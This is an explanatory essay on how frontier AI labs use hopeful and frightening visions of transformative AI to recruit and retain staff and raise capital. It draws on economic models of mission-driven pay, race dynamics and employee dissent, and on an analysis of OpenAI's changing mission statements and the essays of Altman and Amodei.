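# How AI labs use visions of transformative AI to recruit, raise money and keep staff

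## What the visions are and how labs are paid for and staffed

A few companies, known as frontier labs, train the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their leaders say the technology could cure most diseases and make the world rich, or escape human control and kill everyone, and that a great deal depends on who builds it. Labs give this account to the public, job candidates, investors, and employees whom rivals would like to hire. People inside and outside the industry disagree about its effects on these audiences and on the labs themselves, particularly whether it makes a lab more cautious or gives it reasons to continue.

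In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Ivan Vendrov (2026) describes choosing between two job offers in the autumn of 2022. One was a two-month contract on OpenAI's governance team, working with a friend, and the other was a post at Anthropic that looked stressful. A long relationship had just ended and his startup had worn him out, so he leaned towards the contract. Then an Anthropic co-founder took him aside to talk about how to make AI go well. When Vendrov said that government would do nothing until far too late, the co-founder told him he was wrong, that serious people in Washington were watching closely, and that "They trust me." Vendrov writes that, in retrospect, this was the moment he decided to join. A recruiter later asked whether he would pledge to give away two-thirds of his shares, as the co-founders had done. He could not quite tell whether the offer depended on his answer,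 and he said yes.

Vendrov wrote this four years later, mostly from memory, and he warns that it is one junior employee's experience. It is still a useful example. In his account, pay didn't come up in the conversation. He was moved by a claim about Anthropic's role in coming events and, by extension, his own.

### Terms

A *vision* is a lab's public account, hopeful or frightening, of the future its AI will bring and of the lab's part in it. A *mission* is the narrower purpose a lab formally commits itself to in a charter, a certificate of incorporation or a public statement. Anthropic's legal purpose, according to its *Form S-1* (2026), is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly and "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The company also tells applicants on its careers page, *Join the team*, that the mission is "the final arbiter in our decisions".

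Three terms for the technology recur, and people often use them interchangeably. *Transformative AI* is AI that would change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. It is defined by its effects, so a system could qualify while remaining poor at many things people do well. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI with the ability to match people across most intellectual work, though labs define it differently. OpenAI's 2018 charter refers to systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the term "powerful AI". *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Because these terms are loose, two recruits can join a lab to "build AGI" with quite different systems in mind.

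### Three versions of the story

The visions come in three main versions, which labs mix freely.

In the *abundance* version, AI cures disease, speeds up science and creates so much wealth that today's scarcities seem minor. The appeal is the chance to share in a historic achievement. In the *danger* version, AI may kill everyone or permanently disempower humanity, so careful people must be the ones to build it. In the *rivalry* version, a less scrupulous company or an authoritarian state will build it first unless the lab does.

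The danger version depends on the rivalry version. If nobody else could build the technology, the obvious response to a serious chance of extinction would be not to build it. Danger becomes a reason to join a lab only when people expect others to go ahead anyway. This is the core of *the race argument*, the claim that a careful lab should stay in the lead because a less careful one would otherwise take it.

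OpenAI appeals mostly to the vision of abundance. At *Careers at the Frontier* (2025), an online OpenAI event that drew more than 11,000 people, its head of recruiting, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, said people join for the mission, the culture, the cutting-edge research and the colleagues. He put the mission first and described it as bringing AGI to humanity in a responsible and beneficial way. In its summary of the event, OpenAI also appeals a little to rivalry, contrasting AI that reflects democratic values with "autocratic control". Quiñonero Candela was addressing thousands of possible applicants, so his ranking is better evidence of how OpenAI wants to appear than of why its staff joined. Google DeepMind also favours abundance, but with a focus on science. Its leaders present AI as a tool for discovery and point to AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

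Anthropic has built its identity on the dangers of AI. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its president, Daniela Amodei, used the company's stock market debut in November 2026 to stress its "safety-first" culture. But no lab keeps to one version of the vision. In 2023, the heads of all three companies signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Dario Amodei used all three versions in one sentence in November 2026, when he explained why he thinks a halt to AI development would be a mistake. According to *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026), he said "We must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and that the benefits are great and safe development is possible. He added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe development was possible.

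### Why labs need money and people

A frontier lab has to pay for chips, electricity and salaries before it has a model to sell. Large training runs are expensive and their results are uncertain, and each new model needs a larger run. For most of their history, labs have covered the gap between spending and revenue through *funding rounds*, in which a company sells new shares to investors at an agreed price. An investor who pays $1 billion for a tenth of a company values the whole at $10 billion. When current revenue is small, nearly all of that value rests on expectations about the future, which a lab's vision describes.

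By 2026 this picture needs correcting, at least for Anthropic. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from the company's filing that it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion of it, and that its operations brought in more cash than they used in the first half of the year. Revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter. But Anthropic still needs capital for computing power. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy it at roughly $800 billion, about twelve years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Investors who finance these commitments still have to believe that the business will become much larger.

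The other scarce input is people. Lazarus (2025), in *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up*, cites estimates that only about 2,000 people in the world can improve the most advanced models. They can choose among employers, and every serious employer can pay well. A lab that also offers something money can't buy has an advantage, or at least its leaders think so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said "missionaries will beat mercenaries" while Meta was trying to hire away his researchers.

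Employees who believe in the mission are also very well paid. Much of their pay is *equity* (shares or rights to shares), which gains value if the company does. They usually earn it over several years and lose the unearned part if they leave. While the company is private, they can sell shares only when it allows them to. Selling becomes much easier after the company lists on a stock exchange. According to Fore, the average Anthropic employee's stake was worth more than $40 million at the listing price. The enormous holdings of early staff raise that average considerably.

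Equity gives employees a direct interest in the lab's commercial success, and some employees have said so openly. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left a philanthropic foundation for Anthropic in late 2025 to work on the document that sets out how its AI should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* and the discussion beneath it, Carlsmith (2025) accepts that influential staff may lose money, potentially a lot of it, by deciding in favour of safety. He planned to take the equity anyway and keep the decision under review. His reasons for taking it included what he could donate, as well as his own freedom and his family.

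Anthropic's legal form is meant to limit the influence of money on the company. It is a *public benefit corporation*, a US company that must balance its shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Anthropic says its directors have to weigh stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the public purpose in its certificate of incorporation. This allows directors to put safety ahead of profit but does much less to compel them to. The law does not fix how much each consideration should count, and in Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders above a minimum stake can enforce the balancing requirement. A member of the public who thinks the company has neglected humanity cannot sue on that ground.

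### From DeepMind to the stock market

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, when few respectable researchers would say in public that they were trying to build general intelligence. Google bought it in 2014. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015, promising to work for humanity as a whole without needing to earn a return. Donations did not cover the computing power its leaders wanted, so in 2019 they created a for-profit arm that could sell stakes to investors, with a cap on returns (100 times the investment for the earliest backers). Microsoft invested $1 billion that year.

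Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Former employees told Nolan that the group thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and did not trust them with such a powerful technology; some added that Altman and Dario Amodei did not get on. Most of Anthropic's early staff came from the community of researchers who worry about AI risk, and many came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Anthropic's reputation for caution soon helped it recruit. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Within weeks he joined Anthropic to do much the same job. Lazzaro (2024), in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, took this as a sign that a lab's safety record was starting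 to affect its ability to compete for staff.

In 2025 that contest turned into a pay war, and Meta reportedly offered signing bonuses above $100 million. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its S-1, the document a company gives the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. In it, the company warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic still sold 980 million shares at $83 each on November 19, becoming the first major AI lab to list its shares. No company had ever raised more in an initial public offering, according to ABC News (*Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026).

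### Four questions

Anecdotes like Vendrov's raise four separate questions, and the answer to one does not settle the others.

1. Does the vision attract people who would otherwise work elsewhere, or accept less pay?
2. Does it raise money that a plainer business plan would not?
3. Does it change how much risk a lab is willing to take?
4. Does it encourage employees to object on safety grounds, or discourage them?

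The last two are the hardest, because the same belief can lead to opposite actions. Carlsmith thinks there is a double-digit percentage chance that this technology destroys humanity's future, and that Anthropic could help cause that. He believes no private company should be able to impose such a risk, but he joined Anthropic because he feels worse when he imagines the AI industry without it. Someone with his views might be the first to object when a lab cuts corners, or might let it pass, reasoning that a weaker Anthropic would leave the field to worse companies.

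### Belief and strategy

Critics of the labs often treat warnings about AI's dangers as marketing, while defenders reply that the labs' leaders plainly mean them. Both can be right, because a leader can sincerely believe a warning and still be strategic about it, choosing when and to whom to voice it because of what it will bring in.

Amodei says many recruits chose Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He told a conference in 2024 that after a rival has heard this five times, it gets sick of it and sets up a team to do the same thing. If he is right that safety practices attract recruits and that losing recruits pushes rivals to copy those practices, a lab would want to advertise its safety work whether it cared only about safety or only about hiring.

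A lab's sacrifices are weaker evidence of conviction than one would hope. Anthropic lost government contracts because it refused to give the US military unrestricted use of its models. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, points out that its Claude app then climbed to first place in the US app store, and that nobody outside could say whether the refusal had left the company worse off on balance. Small internal episodes are perhaps better evidence, if only because they had no outside audience. Vendrov remembers that the company once brought in a sushi chef for the staff. The next day a co-founder complained on the internal chat that it set the wrong tone and that he would have preferred rice and beans.

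*Motivated reasoning* falls between sincerity and calculation. It means reaching a conclusion because it is comfortable or useful, while believing one has weighed the evidence. In the discussion beneath Carlsmith's post, another Anthropic employee wrote that they did not notice equity affecting their decisions at all when they argued inside the company for things that would cost it money. A reader objected that people are not aware of everything that sways them. The employee accepted that this was a risk but maintained that equity was only a "tiny tiny fraction" of the pressure on their judgement. They listed other influences, including a secure high-status job, the social environment and the appeal of being in the know. The reader has a point, which also applies to critics' motives. Because introspection cannot settle the matter, the actions of labs and their staff are better evidence than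 what they report about themselves.

### Who joins and what the job does to them

Nearly all the evidence about lab employees is also open to *selection effects*, which are differences caused by who joins or stays rather than by what the organisation does to them. In an invented example, 60 per cent of a lab's engineers are very worried about extinction, against 20 per cent of similar engineers elsewhere. This gap would appear without anyone changing their mind if worried engineers were six times as likely as the others to take the job, so it would not show that working at the lab makes people worried.

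Anthropic deliberately screens all candidates with a culture interview. One candidate told Mills they were asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Another wrote on an anonymous forum that they had admitted they would not be happy, and that the interviewer did not seem to like the answer. The interview may not filter candidates well, because some pay thousands of dollars for coaching and anyone can prepare a suitable answer now that the press has reported the question.

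The workplace also influences what employees believe, and its leaders intend it to. Amodei said in a podcast interview that he spends "a third, maybe 40%" of his time on Anthropic's culture (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Vendrov describes the effect on him as an employee. Within weeks of starting, he doubted that the company's alignment research, its work on making AI systems behave as intended, would hold up for stronger systems. He suppressed his doubts because his colleagues were brilliant and the leadership took criticism well. By December he felt the company was not doing what mattered, but he could not win any of the arguments. Carlsmith worried before he joined that he would be entering an "echo-chamber-y" environment. Outsiders can at least compare what he writes later with the views he published at length before he arrived, but most employees have no such record.

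The two effects can work against each other. A vision of danger may attract people inclined to object, and the job may then make them less inclined to do so, leaving a lab that looks like any other on the surface. The mix of motives among staff also shifts as a company grows. When Vendrov started, about forty people worked in Anthropic's office. Even then, when someone said at lunch that everyone was there because they worried about existential risk, a colleague replied that some of them just thought the technology was really cool. The company now employs more than 5,000 people, and according to a source who spoke to Mills, Amodei has questioned whether the newer ones are joining for the right reasons.

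## How a vision could change pay, funding, risk and dissent in theory

Amodei's doubt about why newer employees join Anthropic is partly about economics, because people's reasons for taking a job affect what an employer has to pay them. Economists have a theory of this, and other theories apply to funding, risk and dissent. Most were developed with schools, chemical firms or railways in mind, and all simplify heavily. They are useful for working out what would have to be true for a vision to have a particular effect, and what evidence would count against it.

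### Pay

In the simplest model, a person accepts a lab's offer if its pay plus the value they place on its mission exceeds a rival's pay. Suppose a lab offers an engineer $600,000 a year, and a rival whose mission means nothing to her offers $900,000. She takes the lab's offer if working on its mission is worth more than $300,000 a year to her.

The $300,000 she gives up in the first case is a *compensating differential*, the pay a worker gives up or demands because of a job's other features. It sets only a lower limit on how much she values the mission. If she also values the rival's mission, the pay she will give up depends only on how much more she values this one. A vision that every frontier lab shares, such as building AGI for everyone's benefit, might draw people out of finance but would give no lab an advantage over the others.

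In 2005 two economists, Besley and Ghatak, in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, built a model that also covers how hard people work. They had schools, charities and public bureaucracies in mind. In the model, an employer hires one worker for a project that succeeds or fails. The worker's effort, e, is the probability of success, and it costs the worker e²/2. The employer cannot observe effort, so it pays a fixed wage w and adds a bonus b if the project succeeds. A motivated worker also gets a personal benefit θ from success, which is larger when the employer's mission matches their own. The worker accepts the job if

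e(b + θ) + w − e²/2 ≥ ū,

where ū is the value of their best alternative. The effort that suits the worker best is b + θ, so motivation is a perfect substitute for bonus pay.

How much an employer saves depends on the worker's alternative. If it is poor, the employer sets the bonus at half the gap between its own gain from success, π, and the worker's motivation, θ, and pays no bonus if the worker cares more than it does. If rivals are bidding hard, the employer has to pay b = √(2(ū − w)) − θ, so the outside market sets the bonus and each unit of motivation lowers it by one unit. Frontier labs are closer to this second case, so very high pay there does not show that the mission is unimportant. The model implies a discount from what the same person could earn elsewhere, and a believer could accept a large discount and still earn millions.

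Equity makes it hard to measure how much pay people give up for a lab's mission, because believing in the vision also raises the value they place on the shares. Suppose a lab offers a salary of $400,000, plus shares that will bring in $1.5 million for each year worked if its vision comes true and nothing otherwise. A rival offers $900,000 in cash. A sceptic who gives the vision a 10 per cent chance values the lab's offer at $550,000, and would have to value the mission at more than $350,000 to accept. A believer who gives it a 40 per cent chance values the same offer at $1 million, and accepts even if he cares nothing for the mission. Someone who compared only his salary with the rival's offer might wrongly conclude that he sacrificed $500,000 a year.

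The more extreme visions could instead make shares less attractive. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone within ten years, or to make everyone so rich that money hardly matters, has less reason to want shares that pay out late. To separate the effect of the mission from the effect of money, a researcher would need to study offers made entirely in cash, or compare people who have the same financial expectations but differ in how much they care about the mission.

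Besley and Ghatak also consider an employer that can choose its mission and commit to it. In their example, the employer does best to choose a mission halfway between its own ideal and the worker's, because the compromise raises effort and lowers the bonus. Amodei's story about rivals setting up safety teams to stop losing recruits fits this result. But workers have to trust the employer to stick to that mission, and Besley and Ghatak see the danger of "mission drift" as a reason to have trustees who safeguard it.

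A commercial change that would otherwise be profitable can leave an employer worse off if it demoralises motivated staff. When outside offers are low and the employer cares more about success than the worker does, the employer's expected payoff is (π + θ)²/4, less the fixed wage. If a change raises π from 0.6 to 0.7 but disappoints the staff, so that θ falls from 0.3 to 0.15, then π + θ falls from 0.9 to 0.85 and the employer loses. A lab's leaders would therefore have a selfish reason to respect the mission as their staff understand it. This protects safety only if the staff care about safety. Employees who joined to build AGI quickly would be just as demoralised by a decision to slow down, and Besley and Ghatak use the model to explain why mission-driven organisations resist change.

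Three of the model's assumptions fit frontier labs badly. In the model, employers can see exactly who is motivated, all workers are equally able, and each worker's motivation is fixed. Labs have to judge motivation from interviews, which candidates can buy coaching for. They also compete for a few exceptional people and try to shape what employees believe after they arrive. Low pay could help screen out people who do not value the mission, since they have no reason to accept less for it, however well they have rehearsed. But a lab whose shares have made its staff rich can no longer screen people this way, which may be part of what worries Amodei.

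If the pay theory is right, then among similarly able people with the same two offers, those who care most about a lab's mission should be more willing to take less money to work there. Researchers have tested this idea in experiments and field studies, mostly in jobs outside AI.

### Funding

Investors cannot work out the odds of a lab's success from past cases, as an insurer does with house fires, because no company has a record of building AGI and selling it. In *Imagined Futures*, the sociologist Beckert (2011) argues that people who cannot calculate the future still need some picture of it in order to act, so they rely on "fictional expectations". These are pictures of a future and its causes that people treat, for the time being, as if they were true. Beckert borrows the word "fiction" from literary theory and does not mean that the expectations are false or that anyone is lying.

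Investors cannot check such a story against the facts when they invest, so its credibility matters most. *What Makes an Imagined Future Credible?* (Beckert, 2024) proposes a model with a storyteller, a person who decides whether to risk resources on the story, and a social setting that influences this person's judgement. For a lab, these might be the chief executive, a fund manager, and the other investors and scientists whose opinions the fund manager trusts. If this is right, recruiting and fundraising probably help each other. A famous researcher who could work anywhere makes a lab's story more believable to investors, and their money buys the computing power that attracts other researchers.

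The *sociology of expectations* is the study of how such promises shape technology. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) presented the field in a journal editorial, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*. Van Lente had already argued for one of its main ideas, that promises turn into requirements, in *Promising technology* (1993). He studied a research project at the chemical company Akzo, the rise of membrane technology and the international race to develop high-definition television. At Akzo, expectations about the project shaped its research agenda and protected it.

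At a frontier lab, for example, the chief executive might promise a far more capable model, and investors might provide money because of that promise. The lab would then hire people and sign long contracts for chips and electricity, while suppliers and customers planned around the new model. By this point the lab could no longer treat the model as one option among several, because it would owe money that only a successful model could earn. Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power are obligations of this kind.

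The promise may also help to make itself true. Suppose a project has a 5 per cent chance of success with $1 billion and a 30 per cent chance with $10 billion, and investors will supply the larger sum only if they think the chance is at least 20 per cent. If they believe the lab's story, they invest and the chance is 30 per cent. Otherwise, the lab makes do with $1 billion and the chance is 5 per cent. Either belief proves accurate, so the lab can improve its chance of success by persuading investors. This works only if lack of money is what holds the project back. If the method cannot work at any price, investors who believe the story lose more money.

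Expectations should matter most before there is anything to sell. Brown and Michael (2003) make this point in *A Sociology of Expectations* about technologies that need continuing investment but have not yet shown practical value. The vision should therefore count for less in valuing Anthropic, which now has large revenues, than in valuing a new lab with no product.

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, gives a more hostile account. The paper defines "deep hype" as promises about transforming civilisation so far in the future that they are nearly impossible to check now, so they can keep attracting money after an ordinary fad would have faded. This fairly describes claims about what superintelligence will eventually do for humanity. It explains the whole investment boom less well, because labs also make claims about revenue and the next model that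 investors can check within months. The paper's evidence is statements and documents from leading figures in AI, which can show what those figures promised but not whether investors would have invested less in a plainer plan.

For *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, Galanos (2023) interviewed 25 AI specialists based in Britain, mostly between 2017 and 2019. Many admitted that they often had to exaggerate slightly to convince funders. They also thought hype could harm their research, because people came to expect or fear more than researchers could deliver. They had reason to worry, because investors had lost trust in AI researchers after earlier promises failed. The interviewees did not work at today's frontier labs, but their answers suggest that modest exaggeration can be a routine part of raising money, even among people who dislike it.

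A good test would compare two labs with similar technology, staff and revenue, one with a grand vision and the other with a modest business plan. If investors valued them equally, the vision would have little effect on valuation. No such pair exists, and the labs with the grandest visions also tend to have the best models.

### Risk

Once a lab has taken on these obligations, it has strong reasons to build the next model before its competitors do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled a race of this kind two years before OpenAI was founded. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster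 with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's own safety level, however careful the other teams were.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if another team builds a safe AI, where e is *enmity* (in the pay model, e meant effort). A team does not mind who wins if e = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Take the case in which no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. If a team trims its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning in a rival's place is worth s × e to it. The cut also makes its AI more dangerous in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at

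s = µ/(en),

or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each settles on s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. If the two teams' enmity falls by half, both choose full safety and the danger disappears.

When the two hostile teams can see each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent. The leading team's safety level then equals its lead divided by e, so it takes the fewest precautions when the race is close.

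The rivalry version of the vision affects e, the enmity between teams. Leaders who tell their staff that an authoritarian state's victory would be as bad as extinction are asking them to accept an enmity of 1. Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity by building trust between groups, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

The model treats AI development as a race with one finish line and one winner, but real labs release competing systems within months of each other. It also assumes that precautions always slow a team down. If safety work attracts recruits, as Amodei says it does, a careful lab may fall behind less than the model implies, or not at all.

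Enmity in the model concerns a rival's success, but the race argument is usually about a rival's failure to make its AI safe, so that argument needs a separate calculation. Suppose a lab thinks its own AI is 90 per cent likely to be safe and its rival's 70 per cent, and that each is equally likely to lead. The overall chance of a safe outcome is then 80 per cent. Taking a shortcut in testing would lower the lab's own figure to 85 per cent but raise its chance of leading to 80 per cent. By the lab's own estimates, this less careful choice would raise the overall chance of a safe outcome to 82 per cent (0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 70).

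The result depends on those estimates and on the rival staying put.

| What is actually true | Chance of a safe outcome without the shortcut | With the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's estimates are right | 80% | 82% |
| The rival's AI is 85% likely to be safe | 87.5% | 85% |
| The lab's own AI is 80% likely to be safe, and 75% after the shortcut | 75% | 74% |
| The rival answers with a similar shortcut, restoring even odds and cutting its own figure to 65% | 80% | 75% |

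The gain from the shortcut is the increase in the lab's odds of leading multiplied by the safety advantage it still has over its rival afterwards, or 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 percentage points. The loss is the safety it gives up multiplied by its original odds of leading, or 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 points. With the other figures unchanged, the shortcut stops being worthwhile once the rival's AI is more than about 77 per cent likely to be safe. A lab that underestimates its rival's safety by a few points could therefore take a harmful shortcut in good faith.

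People who trust a lab more than its rivals are more likely to join it, so its staff would probably rate it the safest even if all labs were equally safe. Staff at two labs could each put their own lab's chance of developing AI safely at 90 per cent and the other's at 70. They can't both be right, but both labs would have a reason to take the shortcut. Motivated reasoning may also bias their estimates, because anyone who owns shares in a lab has a financial reason to conclude that it should press ahead.

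The race argument can still be correct. If the rival really is at 70 per cent and will not respond, refusing the shortcut lowers the chance of a safe outcome by two percentage points. A lab that refused every such trade would sometimes make the world less safe, so critics have to show that the estimates are wrong or that rivals will respond.

If the theory is right, we should see labs relax their precautions as competitors catch up, and the labs with the lowest opinion of their competitors should relax them most. A lab that kept costly precautions while losing its lead to a company it considered reckless would be evidence against the theory. A lab that relaxed its precautions in that situation would be weaker evidence for it, because a company with no vision at all might also cut testing when it was losing customers. What people inside the lab wrote while making the decision would help show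 whether the vision or commercial pressure led to it.

### Dissent

An employee who thinks the lab has got this calculation wrong can object, leave or keep quiet. The economist Albert Hirschman analysed this choice in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. *Exit* means leaving an organisation, and *voice* means trying to change it from within. Voice takes time and effort and may fail, so when leaving is easy, many people leave. The organisation may then lose the members who care most about quality and would have complained most effectively. Hirschman thought *loyalty*, an attachment to the organisation, could keep these people there long enough for voice to work.

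This argument seems to fit frontier labs well. If the employees most worried about safety resigned at the first disappointment, the lab would be left with people who worried less. Believing in the mission gives worried employees a reason to stay and argue. But attachment to the mission can also make criticism feel like betrayal, especially if colleagues think the criticism will help a less careful competitor.

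A small calculation shows how the same belief can produce both effects. Suppose an employee has a 10 per cent chance of changing a decision by objecting, and a better decision is worth 100 to her, in arbitrary units. Objecting takes effort and strains her relations with colleagues, a burden of 8 in the same units. Her expected gain is 10, so she objects, for a net gain of 2. If she becomes more devoted to the mission and a better decision is worth 150 to her, her expected gain rises to 15. If her devotion also raises the burden to 12, she still objects, and her net gain rises to 3. If it raises the burden to 20, because she now feels that she is letting down friends and aiding a rival, she keeps quiet even though she cares more about the decision than before.

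The 10 per cent can also change. Hirschman argued that voice works better when the speaker might credibly leave. A researcher whom competitors are trying to hire can make leaders listen, unless the leaders are sure she would stay. Equity she has not yet earned also makes her threat to leave less credible. A non-disparagement agreement, in which a current or former employee promises not to criticise the company, makes speaking out riskier and can still apply after the employee leaves.

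Hirschman also saw a difficulty with leaving an organisation whose failures harm everyone. A customer who stops buying a bad car has escaped the problem, but a researcher who resigns from a lab is no safer from a catastrophe the lab might cause. Hirschman thought that as things got worse, people in this position could become more convinced that they had to stay to prevent something worse still. The danger version of the vision encourages this reasoning. An employee who believes that the stakes are enormous and that her replacement would care less can treat almost any deterioration as another reason to stay. She may be right, but it is hard to say what would persuade her to leave.

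If loyalty makes employees more willing to speak up, those most committed to the mission should object inside the lab first and resign only if that fails. They should also win some of the arguments. If loyalty makes criticism feel like betrayal, they should object less often than equally worried colleagues who are less attached to the lab, and many of those who leave should voice their criticisms only afterwards. Resignation counts can't distinguish between these possibilities, because a lab with few departures may have contented staff, effective internal debate or people who are afraid to speak. It is more useful to know whether those who left had objected beforehand, and how their managers and colleagues responded.

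## What public mission statements and leaders' essays say

Mission statements and leaders' essays are the easiest evidence to collect. They record what a lab promised and when, and anyone can compare old and new versions. But they don't show who believed them. An engineer may have joined OpenAI without reading its Charter, and an investor may have bought shares without being convinced by Altman's essays.

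### OpenAI's changing promises

OpenAI's founders already expressed both hope and fear when they announced the organization in December 2015. They wrote that it was hard to fathom how much human-level AI could benefit society, and "equally hard to imagine" how much damage it could do.

As a non-profit, OpenAI has to describe its mission in its annual tax return, and the US tax authority can use that description to judge whether OpenAI still deserves its tax exemption. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, Willison (2026) extracted the wording from the returns for 2016 to 2024.

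| Return for | OpenAI's wording |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Aims to benefit "humanity as a whole, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", to help the world build safe AI, and to share its plans openly |
| 2018 | Drops the promise to share its plans and work as part of a larger community |
| 2020 | Drops "as a whole" |
| 2021 | Now aims to develop and deploy safe AI itself, instead of helping the world to build it |
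| 2022 | Adds "safely", so that the AI "safely benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | Cuts everything except one sentence, about ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity" |

Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, connected the removal of "safely" with OpenAI's restructuring into a for-profit company. The word had appeared in only two tax returns, but OpenAI had promised safe AI in other words since 2016, so the 2024 return was the first with no mention of safety. OpenAI may simply have been adopting the wording of its 2018 Charter, which stated the mission in the same sentence that remains. OpenAI also kept the phrase about financial return in every filing up to 2023, although the phrase had been out of date since 2019, when its for-profit arm opened to investors.

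OpenAI made more specific commitments in its Charter. It declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is an obligation to put someone else's interests first. OpenAI also worried that late-stage AGI development might become a race with no time for precautions, so it promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

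In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a lab that kept this promise would have almost no enmity towards a careful rival. But OpenAI would decide for itself which rivals were careful. OpenAI also argued in the Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not give it enough influence.

In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the promise to step aside and assist, along with the cap on investors' returns, as ways of aligning the company's incentives with a good outcome. OpenAI gave up the cap in its 2025 restructuring. In April 2026, Altman published five new principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes*, a news report on index.vn, noted that the promise was missing and called this a 180-degree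 shift. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* found that the emphasis had moved from safety towards prosperity and who benefits from automation.

OpenAI's *Our principles* leaves out an earlier promise but does not reverse it, so "180-degree" is too strong a description of the change. The passage on resilience still refers to dealing with problems "before proceeding further with our work". But under "adaptability" the company says it expects to revise its principles, and it promises only to be open about when, how and why. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* interprets this as reserving the right to change course. This matters to an employee who wants to object, because a principle that the company expects to revise gives her much less to hold it to than a promise with a stated trigger. The mission itself has not changed. In its policy agenda of June 2026, OpenAI (2026) stated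 it in the same words as in the Charter.

### Two essays from the autumn of 2024

Altman published "The Intelligence Age", about a thousand words long, on his website on September 23, 2024. Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace", about ten times as long, followed in October. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares the two using critical discourse analysis, a form of close reading that examines how a text's wording and omissions support its author's authority. It finds four rhetorical operations in both essays and concludes that they come more from the labs' position than from their leaders' personalities. This is one reader's interpretation of two texts, and it has no scoring method that a second reader could repeat, so the best way to check it is to read the essays. Losey's *Can AI Really Save the Future?*, a lawyer's commentary, reproduces most of Altman's.

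Barkett's term *self-exemption* means disclaiming the role of prophet and then playing it. Amodei explains that he has said little about AI's benefits because he does not want to sound like a propagandist and dislikes leaders who talk "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". He then predicts the elimination of most cancer and a human lifespan of 150 years. Barkett is right about this contrast, but Amodei also limits his predictions. He lists five things that would slow down even a very intelligent system, such as the time experiments take. He doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year, and he is less confident about ending poverty than about curing disease. Barkett is therefore wrong to claim that the disclaimers do nothing to narrow the predictions.

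Altman barely disclaims anything in his essay. Barkett cites his admission that the coming age "will not be an entirely positive story" as evidence of a disclaimer, but Altman is only conceding a risk there.

The second operation is *teleological naturalization*, which means presenting the choices of companies and investors as the next stage of history. Altman writes that "the path to the Intelligence Age is paved with compute, energy, and human will". Barkett objects that the word "path" implies a route that already exists, and that Altman's summary of the field's progress, "deep learning worked", hides the decisions and money behind it. Altman does acknowledge some of these in his next line, "we dedicated increasing resources to it", but he remains confident that superintelligence will arrive. Amodei thinks the basic development of AI "seems inevitable" unless the risks derail everything,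 though he attributes this to "powerful market forces" rather than destiny.

Barkett's reading is wrong about politics. Barkett says Amodei projects democratic values as eternal, citing his phrase "eternal 1991", which describes a world where democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. But Amodei writes only that this could follow, on an optimistic view, if a difficult strategy succeeds. A few paragraphs earlier, he calls the triumph of liberal democracy "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely". Both men do treat the technology as close to inevitable, and the race argument depends on that premise.

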